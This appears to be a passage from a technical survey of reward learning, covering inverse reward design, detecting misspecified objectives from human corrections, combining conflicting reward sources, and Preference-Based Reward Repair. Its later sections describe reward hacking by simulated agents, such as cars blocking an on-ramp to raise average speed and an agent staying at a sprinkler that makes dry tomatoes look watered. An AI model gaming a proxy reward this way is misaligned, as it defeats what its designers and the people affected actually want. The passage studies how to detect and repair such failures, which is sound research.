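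Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on random grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also contained 5% lava. In the simplest version, the agent could recognise lava but the proxy gave no useful reward for it. In a harder version, the agent received 50 numbers for each cell instead of the name of its terrain. The new method reduced how often the agent drove into lava in both versions. Both this method and an agent that took the proxy literally did worse when the designer had first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and the target. The literal agent did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The new method's inference became harder because the classifier transforms the original numbers non-linearly.

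Another test used two sensors whose readings matched for every cell during training. On the test maps, some lava cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Training gave the agent no evidence that either sensor was more reliable, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

The method relies on the designer's judgement about everything that came up in training. If she typed 3 for grass by mistake and the true cost is 1, the agent in the example ends up 98% sure of the wrong cost. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 reduces this to 73%, but also makes the agent learn less from correct proxies. The agent also needs to know the circumstances in which the designer chose the proxy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the agent knows the proxy, the alternatives the designer could have written, and how an agent would behave under each one in a fixed training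 environment.

A cautious agent that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also avoid good things the designer forgot to mention, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

Testing the proxy in more environments would also help. If the designer had watched the agent on a second map with a shortcut through lava, she would have noticed the missing penalty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that combining two kinds of evidence narrows down the possible rewards whenever each resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves open. But in a single environment, most kinds of evidence seem to leave similar ambiguities, so collecting evidence in several environments looks more promising.

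### When no available reward explains the person

Inverse reward design can find the true reward only if that reward is among its candidates. A robot that can represent dirt and grass but not "don't frighten the dog" will never learn that objective, however many tests the designer runs. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) want the robot to detect when none of its candidates is right. Their second source is a person who guides the robot's arm or pushes it while the robot works.

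The robot assumes that people usually choose movements with a low cost. For a candidate objective θ, the probability that a person chooses a movement is proportional to exp(−β · cost). As with the reward designer, β measures how closely the person's choices fit the objective. With β = 0, all movements are equally likely, whatever the objective. Most methods fix β in advance, so the robot treats every movement as evidence for one of its candidate objectives. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate θ and β together.

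Suppose a robot is learning to carry a cup past a laptop to a table. It considers only two objectives, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from the laptop. A person can show it three paths, with these costs:

| Path | Cost if the cup should stay near the table | Cost if it should stay away from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Low, close to the laptop | 0 | 2 |
| Wide of the laptop | 2 | 0 |
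| Away from the person's body | 2 | 1 |

The person chooses the third path because she doesn't want hot coffee near her. A robot with β fixed at 2 assigns this path a probability of 2% under the first objective and 12% under the second. It therefore assigns an 87% probability to her caring about the laptop, although neither objective explains her choice well.

Now suppose the robot considers β = 0 and β = 2 equally likely at first. With β = 0, the third path has a probability of one third, which is higher than under either objective with β = 2. The robot therefore becomes 83% sure that β is 0, and its belief that she cares about the laptop rises only from 50% to 56%. If she had shown it the low path, it would have become 79% sure that she wanted the cup near the table, so it can still learn from movements that one of its objectives explains well.

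The right response to low confidence depends on the situation. If the robot is carrying an object with someone, it can stop and ask what they want. If someone briefly pushes it during a task, it can ignore the push and continue. Bobu and colleagues describe both options and count β as too low when it falls below a fixed threshold.

### Learning less from a push

Estimating θ and β together is too slow while the robot is moving, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut for physical corrections. They compare the person's push u with the gentlest push u* that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

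β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight the robot assumes people give to effort. If a person pushes the arm straight down, she brings the cup closer to the table efficiently, so β is high. If she twists the arm to level a tilted cup, she may also lower it slightly, but a much gentler push would have lowered it by the same amount, so β is low.

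The robot then adjusts its objective by

θ ← θ − α · p · (change in features),

where α sets the size of the adjustment and p is roughly the probability that the known features explain the push. Ordinary methods always use p = 1. To find out how β relates to p, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot could explain.

In one example, the only feature the robot could represent was its distance to the table, and a person kept pushing its arm so that it would hold a mug upright. With the ordinary method, the robot learned a false preference about the table and its movements began to oscillate. With the new method, it changed its objective much less and moved smoothly. Both methods learned the right objective when the person pushed the arm towards the table. Neither could learn to keep the mug upright, because detecting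 that a feature is missing doesn't add it to the robot's objective.

Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. When people avoided the laptop and the robot had a feature for distance from the laptop, it learned the correct objective from a single good demonstration, with a high β. Using all 12 people's demonstrations lowered β slightly because some people's movements were clumsier.

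β is therefore a limited warning sign. A low value may mean that the person wants something the robot can't represent, or that she is bad at guiding a robot arm. It is more dangerous for the robot to become confident in the wrong objective. This happens if she keeps the cup low because it is fragile, since her guidance also fits a preference for staying near the table perfectly well.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that an unmodelled wish can look like slight noise, especially when the robot has many candidates to choose from. Only more varied input would reveal the problem, such as a demonstration in which the cup has to travel far from any table. The method also assumes that people push in the direction they really want, so someone who efficiently pushes the robot towards a bad outcome will produce a high β.

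### What to keep when two sources disagree

A robot may also receive two complete reward functions from different sources. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A program that learns from her words infers that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her behaviour infers that she prefers cake, so at least one of them has high confidence in a wrong answer.

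Multiplying the two sources' probabilities, as Bayes' rule seems to suggest, can go badly wrong when the sources conflict. Suppose the first program gives toast 98%, pasta 1.99% and cake 0.01%, while the second gives cake 98%, pasta 1.99% and toast 0.01%. Multiplying these and rescaling the results gives pasta a probability of 67%, although both programs gave it less than 2%.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the agent should become less certain when its sources conflict, keeping open any option that might be right while still using whatever the sources agree on. In their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), a program simulates an agent that follows one source's reward on some runs and the other source's reward on the rest. It then finds a single reward that explains this mixture of behaviour. Repeating this with different mixtures produces a distribution over rewards.

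Every reward in this distribution leads to behaviour that on average mixes what the two sources recommend. If both lead the agent to use soap equally often when it washes dishes, every reward in the distribution does the same. Following any of these rewards also gives the agent an average true return at least as high as following the worse source would. If following one source would earn 10 points on average and following the other would lose 50, the agent can't lose more than 50 on average. This guarantee is no better than the worst outcome of choosing a source at random, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that no method of combining two rewards can guarantee more.

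### Cake, toast or pasta

The right response to a conflict between sources depends on what kind of mistake they have made. Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate this with an example of a small kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but can't undo any of these steps. Both sources give 1 point for pasta, but one gives 3 for cake and none for toast, while the other does the reverse.

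If one source is completely right, Alice wants either cake or toast. The agent should make dough, which it needs for both, and then stop until it knows more. MIRD leads to this behaviour.

But each source may be partly wrong. If the first is right that toast is worth nothing and the second is right that cake is worth nothing, Alice wants pasta. A variant called MIRD-IF allows for such combinations by taking the value of each feature from either source. The agent then saves the flour, since making dough would rule out pasta. An agent can't follow both strategies, and nothing in the two reward functions shows which mistake is more likely.

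The truth may also lie between the two sources. Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, and the options are a nine-hour flight for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. She might be happiest with one of the two middle flights, but an assistant that considered only the extremes wouldn't ask about them.

The agent in the kitchen penalizes any action that would reduce what it could later achieve under the possible rewards. It applies the penalty only when it chooses its next action, so it can begin a plan that includes irreversible steps and pause just before one of them.

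All of this helps only if the sources disagree. In another test, both sources rewarded only cake, and six of the seven methods that Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared led the agent to make a cake. The seventh did not, because it treated the two rewards as noisy measurements and allowed for the possibility that cake was undesirable. They count this as a failure, which is reasonable if the sources are right. But if both sources were wrong about cake, the seventh method would be the only one that kept the agent from making it.

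Agreement between two sources is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two designers who copied their reward from the same textbook provide little more evidence than one.

### Repairing the proxy

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy works well where the designer tested it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies proxies that fail even there. In one example, a designer wants self-driving cars to improve traffic flow and rewards them for a high average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramp so that no other vehicles can join the highway and slow traffic. Inverse reward design would treat this behaviour as evidence that the designer wants the ramp blocked.

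Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), uses people's judgements about what the agent does. Someone who couldn't write a correct reward for traffic may still recognise that a blocked ramp is bad. The method also needs a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent learns a policy from the current reward, which at first is the proxy.
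2. A program records trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. A person compares pairs of trajectories, one from each policy, and chooses the better one in each pair.
4. The program uses all the choices so far to learn a correction, and adds it to the original proxy.

The repaired reward for a step from s to s′ with action a is

r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

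where a neural network computes the correction g. The method adds g to the reward in the same way as a shaping reward, but its purpose is to change the optimal policy. It also assumes that people are more likely to choose the trajectory with the higher true return, and that they make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.

There are usually many corrections that fit the person's choices. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a trajectory that blocks the ramp and 6 to one from the reference policy, and the person prefers the second. The program can add 5 points to the second or take 5 away from the first. To choose between them, it minimises a loss with three terms:

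L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

- L_pref is the usual loss for learning from comparisons, and is low when the repaired reward predicts the person's choices well.
- L⁺ penalises any correction to trajectories that the original proxy already ranked correctly. For each such pair, it adds up the squares of the two total corrections, and then averages over the pairs.
- L⁻ covers the pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, and penalises only corrections to the trajectory that the person preferred.

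In the traffic example, raising the reward of the preferred trajectory and lowering the reward of the other one reverse the ranking by the same margin, so L_pref is the same for both corrections. But L⁻ is 25 for the first correction and 0 for the second, so the program makes blocking the ramp less attractive instead of making the reference policy more attractive.

This matters because the reference policy may be mediocre. In a grid world where the agent has to water tomatoes, the reference policy visited only three of them. Without the two penalties, the program learned high rewards for those three, and the agent stopped exploring the rest of the grid. With the penalties, the agent abandons the behaviour the person rejected and tries the one with the next-highest proxy reward.

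The penalties suit a proxy that rewards bad behaviour too highly. A proxy may also undervalue good behaviour, in which case the program has to raise some rewards. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ therefore shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, and the comparisons gradually come to determine the correction.

### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the regret of one version of PBRR after T rounds is at most proportional to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret here measures how far the two policies in each comparison fall short of the best possible policy, added up over all rounds. The limit on the average shortfall per round is therefore proportional to 1/√T, so it halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The limit on regret matches that of earlier methods that learn the whole reward from comparisons, up to a constant factor.

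The proof requires the true return to be a weighted sum of known features, and it requires the program to follow an extra exploration rule. When comparing the current policy with the reference policy would reveal too little, the program must look at the policies that could still be optimal and compare the two whose difference is most uncertain. Finding these two policies is impractical in large environments, so the main experiments leave the rule out, and the regret limit doesn't apply to them. In a separate test with the rule, in three random environments with six states each, regret grew more slowly than √T. That test used much narrower confidence ranges than the theorem does, because with the theorem's ranges the program never ruled out any policy.

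For the version without extra exploration, a different theorem guarantees that once the agent's policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. But the proof assumes that people never make mistakes and compare every trajectory the two policies can produce, whereas the experiments used noisy choices and a limited sample of trajectories. Even under these assumptions, the agent's policy could still be poor if the reference policy is poor.

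An agent can beat the reference policy without reaching the optimum, as a choice between four options shows. Suppose the proxy ranks the first option highest and the fourth next, while the reference policy always takes the third. The person prefers the third to the first, so the program lowers the reward for the first, and the agent switches to the fourth. The person and the proxy both rank the fourth above the third, so the program changes nothing more. The agent never tries the second option, even if it is the best. AdvisoRL's agent can get stuck in a similar way when it takes a needless detour and receives exactly the rewards it predicted.

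### Four proxies that fail

The experiments used four simulated tasks with proxies that are known to cause bad behaviour:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What the agent learns to do | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | It pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Stay at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Traffic | It pays for a high average speed | Block the on-ramp | 361 |
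| Insulin for diabetes | It puts the cost of treatment first | Save money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic rules | It leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |

The program records the same number of trajectories from each policy and compares every trajectory from one with every trajectory from the other, so the number of comparisons is always a square. For the tomatoes, 19 trajectories from each policy give 19² = 361 comparisons.

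Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with several alternatives. Some learned a reward from comparisons alone, some learned a correction by other means, and one used the uncorrected proxy but kept the agent close to the reference policy. After two rounds, PBRR did much better than all of them on three tasks. On the traffic task, it did about as well as a method that learned the reward from scratch. Two rounds take 722 comparisons each for the tomato and traffic tasks, 3,042 for the insulin task and 12,482 for the pandemic task.

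The main results are averages over three runs. The researchers later added six more runs of PBRR and the four alternatives that learn from comparisons. PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic, and none was significantly better than PBRR after the first round of comparisons. PBRR also outperformed its reference policy on all four tasks.

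The alternatives failed. One program learned from scratch, using 1,800 comparisons about tomatoes. People had preferred trajectories with more visits to tomatoes, so the program rewarded every visit, and the agent stayed at a single tomato. Another method, published by Cao and colleagues in 2025, also adds a learned correction to a proxy but doesn't compare the agent with a reference policy. Its agent kept going to the sprinkler, so the program's data showed differences only between the few tomatoes along the way. Cao and colleagues had reported good results on robot tasks, where the proxy probably led the agent in roughly the right direction from the start.

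### When PBRR struggles

PBRR depends more on the proxy reward than on the reference policy. Its performance hardly changed when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a random reference policy. But when they started with a random reward function on the tomato task, PBRR didn't come close to the best result. They recommend learning the reward from scratch if the designer can't write a proxy with some useful information. A proxy that penalised three of the nine tomatoes was still good enough, although repairing it took more comparisons.

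The repaired reward can also fail if an agent trains on it for too long. In the insulin task, performance eventually fell when a new agent trained for many more steps than the agents used during the repair. The program had corrected the mistakes that those agents found in that much training, and the new agent presumably found others by training longer. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks.

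A program simulated the human comparisons. It calculated the true return of both trajectories and usually chose the one with the higher return. Slightly noisier choices made no difference on the tomato task, but performance dropped when the researchers doubled the noise, which would reduce the program's accuracy on a given pair from, for example, 90% to 75%.

Real people may also differ from the simulation in more systematic ways. Knox and colleagues found earlier that people's choices depend less on the rewards in a short clip than on how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones. Two 2026 papers, one by Park and colleagues and one by Kim and colleagues, argue for measuring the shortfall against what the agent normally does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulate comparisons of complete trajectories partly to avoid this problem, but a person would then have to judge a whole pandemic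 or many hours of blood sugar readings at a time. Making thousands of these judgements would be a lot of work, and the experiments don't show how well people would do it.

Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but shared misconceptions don't. PBRR cannot distinguish a correct choice from a consistently wrong one, so if people kept preferring a worse policy, it would learn to change a proxy that was already right.

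The tomato task shows how easily this could happen. The simulated person knows which tomatoes have water, but a real person judging by appearance would see every tomato as watered whenever the agent stood at the sprinkler, and might well prefer that trajectory. This choice would agree with the proxy, so L⁺ would discourage any correction, and the agent would stay at the sprinkler.
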